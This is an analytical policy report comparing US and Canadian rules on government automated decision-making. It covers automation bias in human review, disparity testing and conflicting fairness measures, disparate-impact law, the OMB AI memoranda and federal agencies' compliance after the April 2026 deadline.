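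Professionals also tend to follow incorrect automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

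The evidence on public officials is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people decided whether to renew a teacher's contract. One experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In a separate experiment with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow a negative assessment when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, but the civil servants didn't show this pattern. So the problem may be partly deference to advice of any kind, and a second human opinion would then have some of the same weaknesses. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have a backlog to work through.

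Backlogs seem to matter a great deal to whether staff override automated decisions. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed the problem more generally in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, describes one of its cases, in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often couldn't use it because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines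 and pressure from their organisations.

### What makes review work better

The usual remedy for automation bias is training, which the Blueprint recommends and the directive's 2023 text requires from Level III upwards. Training is probably necessary but doesn't seem to be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others 85%.

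Explanations are another common suggestion, but the EDPS warned that they don't necessarily help people notice when a system doesn't suit the case in front of them and can even increase overreliance.

Asking more of reviewers can backfire as well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. The same could easily happen to an official who has to justify every override in writing but not every agreement with the system. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a department's choice of reviewers also matters.

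The most promising change is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. With all of these designs, people relied less on wrong suggestions than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation right away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

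IRCC applies the same idea by hiding the system's analysis from officers, which protects them from being swayed by a score they can't check. But an officer who receives an application for full assessment can probably infer that the system didn't approve it, and might read that as a warning sign. IRCC could test this by mixing some routine applications into the pile without telling officers which ones.

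The sample of applications that IRCC sends for full human review is even more useful, as long as the officers don't know what the system concluded. Suppose these officers disagree with the system in 8% of cases, while officers who can see its results in ordinary work override it in 1%. If the two sets of cases are similar, ordinary review is catching about one error in eight. The override rate alone can't show this, because a rate of 1% could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. The Canadian proposal to document overrides would give departments the override rate, but they would also need a blind sample to measure how often officers disagree with the system when they can't see its results. Neither the directive's 2023 text nor the Blueprint calls for such a sample.

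## How does each document deal with discrimination?

A department can get an error rate by having officers redo a sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer, but that rate doesn't show which groups the errors affect. If a visa system got 8% of cases wrong, the rate would be the same whether most of those applicants came from two countries or the errors were spread evenly. To find the difference, the department has to sort the results by group and compare them, which is called a disparity assessment.

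The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out a sequence of steps for dealing with discrimination, including what to do if testing finds it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to test for discrimination but gives little guidance on what to do next, partly because human rights law already covers discriminatory results.

### The Blueprint's steps

For the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, unjustified impacts count as algorithmic discrimination just as unjustified treatment does, so nobody needs to have meant any harm. The technical companion describes what organisations should do, roughly in the order in which they would build a system:

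1. Equity review at the design stage. The organisation examines the data it plans to use, the history behind them, and who could lose out. The groups to consider include rural people and people in persistent poverty, whom US discrimination law mostly doesn't protect.
2. Representative data. The data should reflect the people in the place where the system will run.
3. Proxies. Developers test whether any input correlates closely with a protected trait. If one does, they should remove it and look for a substitute, or at least make sure it doesn't get undue weight.
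4. Accessibility. Designers consider a wide variety of disabilities, follow accessibility standards, and do research with users before and after launch.
5. Disparity assessment. The organisation compares groups on several measures, both before launch and in real use.
6. Mitigation. It compares different models and picks the one with the least adverse impact, or changes the inputs.
7. Monitoring. It repeats the assessment regularly, and more often for riskier systems.
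8. Independent evaluation, with a public report "whenever possible".

One of the Blueprint's examples of a proxy comes from student loans. A lender's model that used education and work history was much more likely to charge higher prices to people who had attended a historically Black college, even after allowing for other credit factors. Such a model can do this without any data on race.

The third step is difficult because income correlates with race in the United States, but a benefits programme can't stop asking about income. In practice, many organisations would do only the minimum, which is to avoid giving such data undue weight, and the Blueprint doesn't define how much weight is undue.

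Testing for proxies and disparities also requires data on race, sex or disability, which many organisations would rather not hold. The Blueprint recommends keeping these data separate from the data the system uses, and accepts tests on a sample of people.

If a disparity remains, the organisation should decide whether it could lead to algorithmic discrimination, cause meaningful harm or violate equity goals. If so, it should mitigate the disparity, and if it can't do so adequately, it should reconsider using the system. For a system already in use, the Blueprint suggests returning to the earlier procedure if that was fairer. An organisation that goes ahead anyway should document the disparity and its justification, but nobody else has to accept that justification. A company can therefore follow the Blueprint and still run a system with a known disparity.

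### The Canadian checks

The April 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to develop processes, before launch, for testing the data and the model for "unintended biases" and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes. After launch, departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule. The directive doesn't specify which groups to compare, which measures to use, or what to do if a test finds a difference.

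The duty to test the model as well as the data is fairly recent. Bitar and colleagues recommended it in the third review, and the Government of Canada listed stronger bias testing among the 2023 amendments. This matters because a model can discriminate even when every record in its data is accurate.

From Level II upwards, departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed specifying that this analysis covers how the system, its data and the final decision might affect different population groups, and what the department plans to do about the risks. Officials would cite data where possible, preferably broken down by gender and by factors such as age, disability and race, and would otherwise note the gaps.

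GBA Plus can reveal problems that a bias test can't. A bias test of the hardship grant compares only people who applied, while a good GBA Plus would also cover women who never apply because the form asks for a lease in their own name.

The questionnaire is more specific about discrimination than the 2023 directive. In the spring 2025 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks officials:

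- whether the algorithm considers protected characteristics, and why
- whether the training and testing data represent the clients
- whether they have looked for proxies
- whether they have compared the system's performance for people of different gender, age, race, language, ethnicity and disability
- which metrics they used to look for bias, and what they did about it

If the comparison found a difference, officials must describe it, say whether it is "justified", and describe any mitigation. They can answer only yes or no on justification, and the form has no space for the reason. The Blueprint is stricter here, because it mainly calls for a written reason when a disparity remains.

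The team behind a visa system could also honestly answer yes to the performance question without comparing applicants from different countries, because nationality isn't among the factors the question lists as examples. Das and colleagues point out that the same formal rule can produce uneven outcomes for applicants depending on their position in the world's visa regimes, and that these differences are hard to record on a form made up largely of yes-or-no and scaled questions.

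### What the fourth review added

Human rights was one of seven topics in the fourth review of Canada's Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments test systems for anything that could infringe human rights and freedoms, and check running systems against human rights obligations. It also proposed listing unacceptable uses in a separate directive. Draft examples included inferring someone's ethnicity from hair and eye colour, and taking police action against individuals based only on a predicted crime score.

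These were proposals, and it is unclear how much of their wording was adopted, because the Government of Canada didn't mention human rights in its summary of the June 2025 amendments. The new questions, however, were kept. In its October 2025 guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes the assessment as covering protected characteristics and performance for clients with "intersectional identity factors", meaning clients who belong to several groups at once, such as older Indigenous women.

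Officials now state whether they have assessed if the system would create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities, whether it conforms to the national accessibility standard for information technology, and whether they have tested it for clients with a variety of disabilities. They can answer no to all three questions and still launch the system, though they must explain some of the answers.

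In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, the federal standards body, published a more demanding reference, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). An edition from the Government of Canada (2025) has sections on preventing bias in data, involving people with disabilities in accessibility testing, and prohibiting surveillance and profiling of them. The body's standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding.

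### A test with 2,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for the hardship grant. The system approves 400 people (40%) in group A and 280 (28%) in group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70.

Under a rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio is below this threshold, and the group would have needed 320 approvals to reach it. The guidelines cover employers, so the rule is only a point of comparison for a grant programme. Neither the Blueprint nor the directive sets a threshold.

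The ratio also doesn't show whether the gap is due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since the gap is more than five times its standard error. With 100 in each group and approvals of 40 and 28, the ratio is still 0.70, but a system that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Small numbers are a particular problem for disability, because a programme may have only a few blind applicants, and combining them with deaf applicants would mix people with different needs.

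This is what the department would have to do with the result:

| Stage | Blueprint | Directive (April 2023 text) with the 2025 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | Parity, performance and calibration measures | A process for testing bias; the department picks the measures |
| Finding the cause | Test inputs as proxies and remove them where possible | State whether anyone has checked for proxies |
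| Reducing the gap | Compare models and choose the least adverse | Describe any mitigation; from Level II, GBA Plus also covers measures to reduce risks |
| If a gap remains | Reconsider the system, or document a justification for using it | State whether the gap is justified |
| Publication | Report with test results, whenever possible | The completed questionnaire |

Suppose the cause is the 30 points for high rent. People in group B more often live with relatives and pay little rent, so they lose points even when they are just as poor. The department tries giving rent 10 points and income 70, without using group membership in the calculation. The system now approves 390 people in group A and 330 in group B, a ratio of 0.85.

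An organisation following the Blueprint should look for an alternative like this. A Canadian department could do the same, but the 2023 text doesn't require it to. Officials might also reasonably decide that the grant is meant to help with high rents, and keep the 30 points. The discussion would then be about the programme's purpose rather than statistics, as it probably should be.

### Why fairness measures conflict

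The office wanted organisations to use three kinds of measure. Parity compares how often each group gets an outcome, as in the 0.70 ratio. Performance measures compare each group's errors. Calibration is about whether a score means the same thing for each group. All three are sensible, but a system usually can't satisfy them all.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Take a system that flags benefit claims for investigation because they may contain an overpayment. Four quantities describe its results for one group:

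- p, the base rate: the share of claims that really do contain an overpayment
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged claims that contain one
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of overpaid claims that the system misses
- the false positive rate: the share of correct claims that the system flags anyway

Out of every claim in the group, the system correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR). For each correct flag, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags, and dividing by the share of correct claims, 1−p, gives

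false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overpaid claims | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
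| Overpaid claims missed | 20% | 20% |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as an innocent person in group B, but the department can correctly reply that a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

The department could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and still have 80% of its flags there be correct. But it would then flag only 125 claims in that group, 100 of them correctly, and miss 400 of the 500 overpayments. To catch 400 at that false positive rate, 94% of its flags in group A would have to be correct, which would require a better model. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

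A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that sold it replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

So it makes sense that the office told organisations to assess all three measures and not to equalise them. But an organisation still has to decide which gap to close, and neither document helps with that choice. For investigations, the false positive rate probably deserves priority, since a wrong flag can leave someone without income for months.

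The World Privacy Forum warned against assessment tools that reduce complex legal ideas, such as disparate impact, to simplified tests. A single pass mark would entirely hide the choice to simplify them.

The base rates may also be wrong. If investigators have always looked harder at group A, they will have found more overpayments there, and the 500 in the table will partly reflect that extra scrutiny. This would affect every measure that relies on those records.

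### When cost stood in for need

The best-known example of a poorly chosen measure comes from software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software, studied in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% qualified automatically.

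The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by about $1,800 a year in this study, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by illness would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

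Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a developer who checked the scores' calibration against cost, the software's own target, would have found nothing wrong. The Blueprint addresses this problem by telling organisations to consider whether the target itself is valid. The Canadian question about proxies concerns the variables a system uses to make decisions, so an official could easily check every input and never question the target.

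The researchers later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. In October 2019, New York's regulators told the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the software didn't discriminate or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule bars health providers that take federal money from discriminating through such tools. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A search for tools that use race would have missed this software, because race wasn't one of its inputs.

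### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law uses the term "disparate impact" for this kind of harm, in which a neutral rule falls harder on one group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A statistical gap alone doesn't decide such a case, because the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The worker can then point to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused. The Blueprint's advice to compare models follows similar reasoning.

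In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of these rules and set out to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". Several agencies followed:

- In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.
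- The consumer finance regulator proposed a similar change for credit in November 2025, and the housing department proposed one for housing in January 2026.

The administration argued that under disparate-impact liability, different outcomes almost automatically create a presumption of discrimination. It said this pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which it also considered discrimination. The Justice Department added that the statute behind its funding rules bans only intentional discrimination.

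The worry about balancing has some basis. The quickest way to fix the 0.70 ratio is to approve 40 more people because they belong to group B. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough.

Civil rights groups, including the Legal Defense Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, objected that the doctrine exposes discrimination that people hide or don't notice, and that a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Their case is especially strong for software. The developers of the healthcare algorithm had left race out, so a test of intent would have cleared them. The fix was to give the algorithm a better prediction target, with no racial quota.

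Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under the 1991 law. The retreat matters more for state benefits systems because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules attached to federal funding, which leaves enforcement to federal agencies.

### Effects without intent in Canadian law

The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federal departments and federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. The Supreme Court of Canada held in the 1980s that human rights law applies to discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. A complainant must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. The organisation must then show that its rule has a genuine justification and that accommodating the person would cause undue hardship.

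A 1999 case from British Columbia shows how this works. The province required forest firefighters to run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. About 65% to 70% of men passed on their first attempts, but only 35% of women. Tawney Meiorin, who had been doing the job well, missed the time by less than a minute and lost her job. The Supreme Court ruled for her because the government hadn't shown that a firefighter needed that level of fitness to work safely.

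An applicant in group B could make a similar complaint about the hardship grant. The Act has no four-fifths rule, so the 0.70 ratio would be evidence, and the department would have to defend the rent points. The yes-or-no question about justification therefore has some legal weight, since a tribunal could later ask for the reason that the form leaves out.

The Act doesn't cover complaints aimed at legislation itself, because in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld rulings that such complaints aren't about a service. The directive also excludes software that only applies clear statutory criteria, so the two gaps overlap. Someone harmed by such criteria would probably have to bring a constitutional challenge, which is slow and expensive.

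Discrimination is also hard to prove. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the risk assessment tools that the federal prison service used on him, because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the service had broken its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, since it had known of the concerns for years and hadn't checked. But Ewert lost his equality claim because he had no evidence that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Only a disparity assessment could have supplied that evidence, and the prison service hadn't done one.

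## Did the Blueprint ever bind US federal agencies?

US federal agencies could ignore the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights without breaking any rule. In its legal disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that the Blueprint "does not constitute U.S. government policy", that agencies didn't have to comply with its principles, and that it created no right enforceable in court. An agency could also follow every principle and still fail to meet its existing legal duties. In Canada, by contrast, a court could rule against the prison service for failing to check its risk tools because that failure broke a statute.

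The Blueprint itself never bound anyone, but many of its practices became binding on federal agencies in March 2024 through a memorandum from another White House office. A reduced version of those requirements still applies. The White House science office, which wrote the Blueprint, had said that it should inform policy where existing law gave no guidance, and that some of its protections would need new laws or policies.

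### The early criticism

In January 2023 Frank Lucas and James Comer, Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). They complained that the Blueprint was sending "conflicting messages" about AI policy, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just published its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered and which NIST had been developing with government, universities and industry since July 2021. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights*, the chairs wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework on "fundamental issues like defining AI" and on what makes an AI system trustworthy.

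Critics had a point about definitions, since the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy deliberately avoided defining AI and wrote the Blueprint to cover nearly any software. But neither document bound companies, so a conflict between the two would matter much more if one became law.

Business groups objected to how the Blueprint was developed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Letter to Director Prabhakar* that stakeholders had not driven the process, even though the Blueprint listed many organisations that the office had met. The complaint is partly fair, because the office's one formal request for information covered only biometrics.

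Prabhakar replied that both documents had "critical roles" in managing risk and that her office worked closely with NIST, FedScoop reported. She added that both would protect intellectual property when outsiders get access to a system to evaluate it.

The opposite criticism was that a voluntary paper would change nothing. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, tested this by searching the public records of the 15 federal departments a year after the Blueprint's publication. Only five mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause. The health department, for example, had published a playbook on trustworthy AI in September 2021, and Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 to comply with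 a 2020 executive order.

Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had little or no effect on the 15 departments in its first year. They acknowledged that officials can follow advice without citing it, and that they hadn't interviewed anyone. Their method also couldn't detect influence inside the White House, where the Blueprint mattered most, because the White House isn't one of the departments.

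### From white paper to memorandum

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), in which he promised to build on both the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind federal agencies, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, had already required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, so its work didn't depend entirely on the order.

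After a month of public comment, OMB issued its memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2025) argue in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the Blueprint "fed directly into" the memorandum. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she knows the history first-hand but also has a stake in it.

The wording of the two documents supports her. Explanations should be "technically valid, meaningful and useful" in the Blueprint and "technologically valid, meaningful, useful" in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both use the phrase "fallback and escalation", and both hold that an opt-out matters most where people reasonably expect a human alternative. OMB also recommended the Blueprint and the NIST framework together as optional sources of further good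 practice, so it evidently thought agencies could use both.

M-24-10 had two categories. AI was "safety-impacting" if it had a significant effect on things like human life or critical infrastructure, and "rights-impacting" if it had one on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to services. In both cases the AI's output had to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. An agency with a rights-impacting system had to do the following:

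- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
- Test the system in conditions close to real use, and have an office that had not helped to develop it review the results.
- Check for proxies and for differences in performance between demographic groups.
- Consult the communities it affected, including on how the opt-out should work.
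- Monitor the system, review it at least once a year, and train the staff who used it.
- Give people notice, a way to appeal to a human, and a way to opt out.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to do all this or stop using the system. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year.

### What changed on the way

M-24-10 was stricter than the Blueprint on discrimination. Under the memo, an agency that couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the AI for its decisions, whereas an organisation following the Blueprint could document a justification for a remaining disparity and continue.

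M-24-10 also covered police work more fully than the Blueprint, whose disclaimer left lawful police activity untouched. OMB presumed that software for assessing individuals' risk in law enforcement affected their rights. National security systems and the intelligence agencies were still exempt. Some commenters warned that an agency could exempt a system by citing a trivial security purpose, according to the response to comments that OMB (2024) published with the memorandum.

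OMB defined the opt-out more precisely than the Blueprint, which offered it "where appropriate". OMB listed exceptions for fraud prevention, cybersecurity and criminal investigations, and let an agency's chief AI officer waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause undue hardship. But it required an opt-out only where "practicable", which left agencies a good deal of discretion.

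OMB weakened the Blueprint's protections on explanation the most. Agencies had to tell people about adverse decisions that involved AI, but they had to explain those decisions only where another rule already required it. OMB put the standards it borrowed from the Blueprint in a footnote, where it also accepted that exact explanations of AI decisions may not be technically feasible. The Blueprint's call for fully transparent models in high-stakes settings therefore had no equivalent.

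The Blueprint also called for outside evaluators, but OMB accepted a reviewer from inside the agency and didn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments. OMB's minimum practices had no counterpart to the Blueprint's data privacy principle because OMB left privacy to its other policies.

M-24-10 covered only federal agencies, so it didn't apply to a state that used an algorithm to cut Medicaid home care, even though federal money pays for much of Medicaid. OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting conditions for federal grants. The ACLU welcomed the broad definition of rights-impacting AI and the rules on publishing waivers, and called on policymakers to fill the remaining gaps.

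### The change of administration

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The view that such rules hold back innovation had become government policy. The new order, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

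Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that M-24-10 stayed in force for the time being. Agencies also still had to publish an inventory of their AI uses, as required by statute and by an order Trump himself had signed in 2020.

The Blueprint had never been policy, so nobody needed to repeal it. It also predated Biden's order by a year, so a review of actions under that order didn't cover it. The paper is now on the archived Biden White House website.

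On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21. M-24-10's minimum practices had been compulsory for only four months. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to comply, so OMB's rules would have allowed an agency that had switched off a non-compliant system in December 2024 to run it again until April 2026.

### What M-25-21 requires

The new memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI". AI still qualifies if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including deciding benefit claims, screening applicants for federal jobs, identifying criminal suspects, and assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country. Friedler and Selbst note that OMB dropped election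 systems and many educational uses from the list.

For high-impact AI, agencies must do seven things:

1. Test the system before launch against the results they expect in the real world.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor performance and look for harm, with periodic human review.
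4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The signature is a useful addition because it makes an identifiable person, rather than a committee, responsible for the decision. Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memoranda more striking than the differences. The two main changes they identify are a more explicit focus on managing risk and less attention to bias and equity.

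That seems right about the structure, but the people on the receiving end lost more than it suggests:

| | Blueprint (October 2022, advice) | M-24-10 (March 2024 to April 2025, binding) | M-25-21 (since April 2025, binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell everyone affected that a system is in use | Tell people likely to be affected, and notify them of adverse decisions | No notice to individuals, except in pilots where possible; an entry in the public inventory |
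| Explanation | How and why any outcome came about | Only where another rule requires it | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Public report with results of disparity tests | Internal document on benefits, risks and data, with independent internal review | The same, plus costs and a signature accepting the risk |
| Human review | Opt-out where appropriate; fallback and appeal | Opt-out and appeal, where practicable | Appeal when appropriate; no opt-out outside pilots |
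| Fairness | Test for disparities and reduce them, or justify what remains | Test for disparities; stop if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe planned measures against unlawful discrimination and monitor for civil rights violations; no test by group |

The last row fits the administration's wider retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. An agency could meet the M-25-21 requirements without comparing approval or error rates between groups. It must still stop using a system if it can't properly reduce the system's risks, but without that comparison it may not discover those risks.

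Suppose a US federal agency ran the hardship grant from the earlier sections. If it used the points table, M-25-21 wouldn't apply, because OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. The Canadian directive could well cover the table. If the agency replaced the table with a model trained on past decisions, OMB would presume that the model was high-impact.

Under the new memorandum, the mother whom the system refused could still appeal to a human, but she would lose most of the information that makes an appeal worth filing. The agency wouldn't have to tell her that a model had been involved or that it had used last year's income. She could look for the model in the agency's inventory, but only if she knew that inventories existed.

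### How OMB enforces it

Each agency must have a chief AI officer, a post that dates from Biden's order. OMB's M-24-10 gave these officers the main responsibility for both promoting AI and managing its risks. M-25-21 keeps both duties but puts more weight on promotion and has the officer "champion" the agency's AI goals. The officer also oversees compliance and can grant waivers, which is a conflict of interest if the agency's leaders reward adoption.

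Larger agencies must also have a governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. Every two years until 2036, every agency must publish a plan for complying with the memorandum or state that it doesn't use AI. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year.

An agency that can't meet the minimum practices for a system must safely discontinue it. There are several ways around this:

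- The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it.
- Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them.
- An agency can conclude that a system on the presumed list isn't really high-impact.

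OMB made the last of these much easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could reach that conclusion, based on a documented risk assessment of the particular system. Now another official can do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, but the agency still has to publish a summary with its reasons.

M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that ignores its requirements and, like the Blueprint, gives the people affected no right to sue. OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone wronged by a federal system therefore has to rely on other law, as Michigan's unemployment claimants did when they sued for a breach of due process.

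### After the April 2026 deadline

The deadline for the minimum practices was 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their old and new inventories. These are some of the results:

| Agency | High-impact uses | What the updated inventory or the agency reported |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1, a tool that removes personal information | All active uses comply |
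| NASA | 1 | Monitoring still in progress and independent review not complete |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | All compliance fields filled in; 4 other uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| State | 2 | Some practices in place, but no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Not all practices in place; a records system relabelled as not high-impact |
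| Energy | 2 deployed before the update | Both relabelled as not high-impact |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and didn't answer the reporters. Waivers were very rare. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

Most agencies that reported had taken some action, and Veterans Affairs, with by far the most high-impact uses in the table, had done a good deal. But the easiest way to comply was to change a system's label. Some of the new labels look reasonable. The two Energy Department uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that is unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about anyone. But outsiders usually have to rely on the agency's own account of whether a new label is justified.

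Homeland Security is the hardest case, since its systems can lead to someone's detention. Law enforcement was its most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and its immigration and border agencies rely heavily on facial recognition. In January 2026 the department rated ELITE, a tool from Palantir, as not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". Varoon Mathur, a former senior adviser on AI at OMB, told FedScoop that the rating was "jarring to see". An address can matter a great deal to the person who lives there, but the department argues that officers don't base a decision on it.

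The department posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that it had generally filled in the risk management fields for its high-impact uses, of which it had more than 50 at various stages. Several changes went the other way:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
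- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted those safeguard entries too, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised the rating of a screening tool to high-impact but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

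ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people with open immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The evidence doesn't show why the agency dropped the tool, or whether the memorandum played a part. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, guessed that it hadn't helped.

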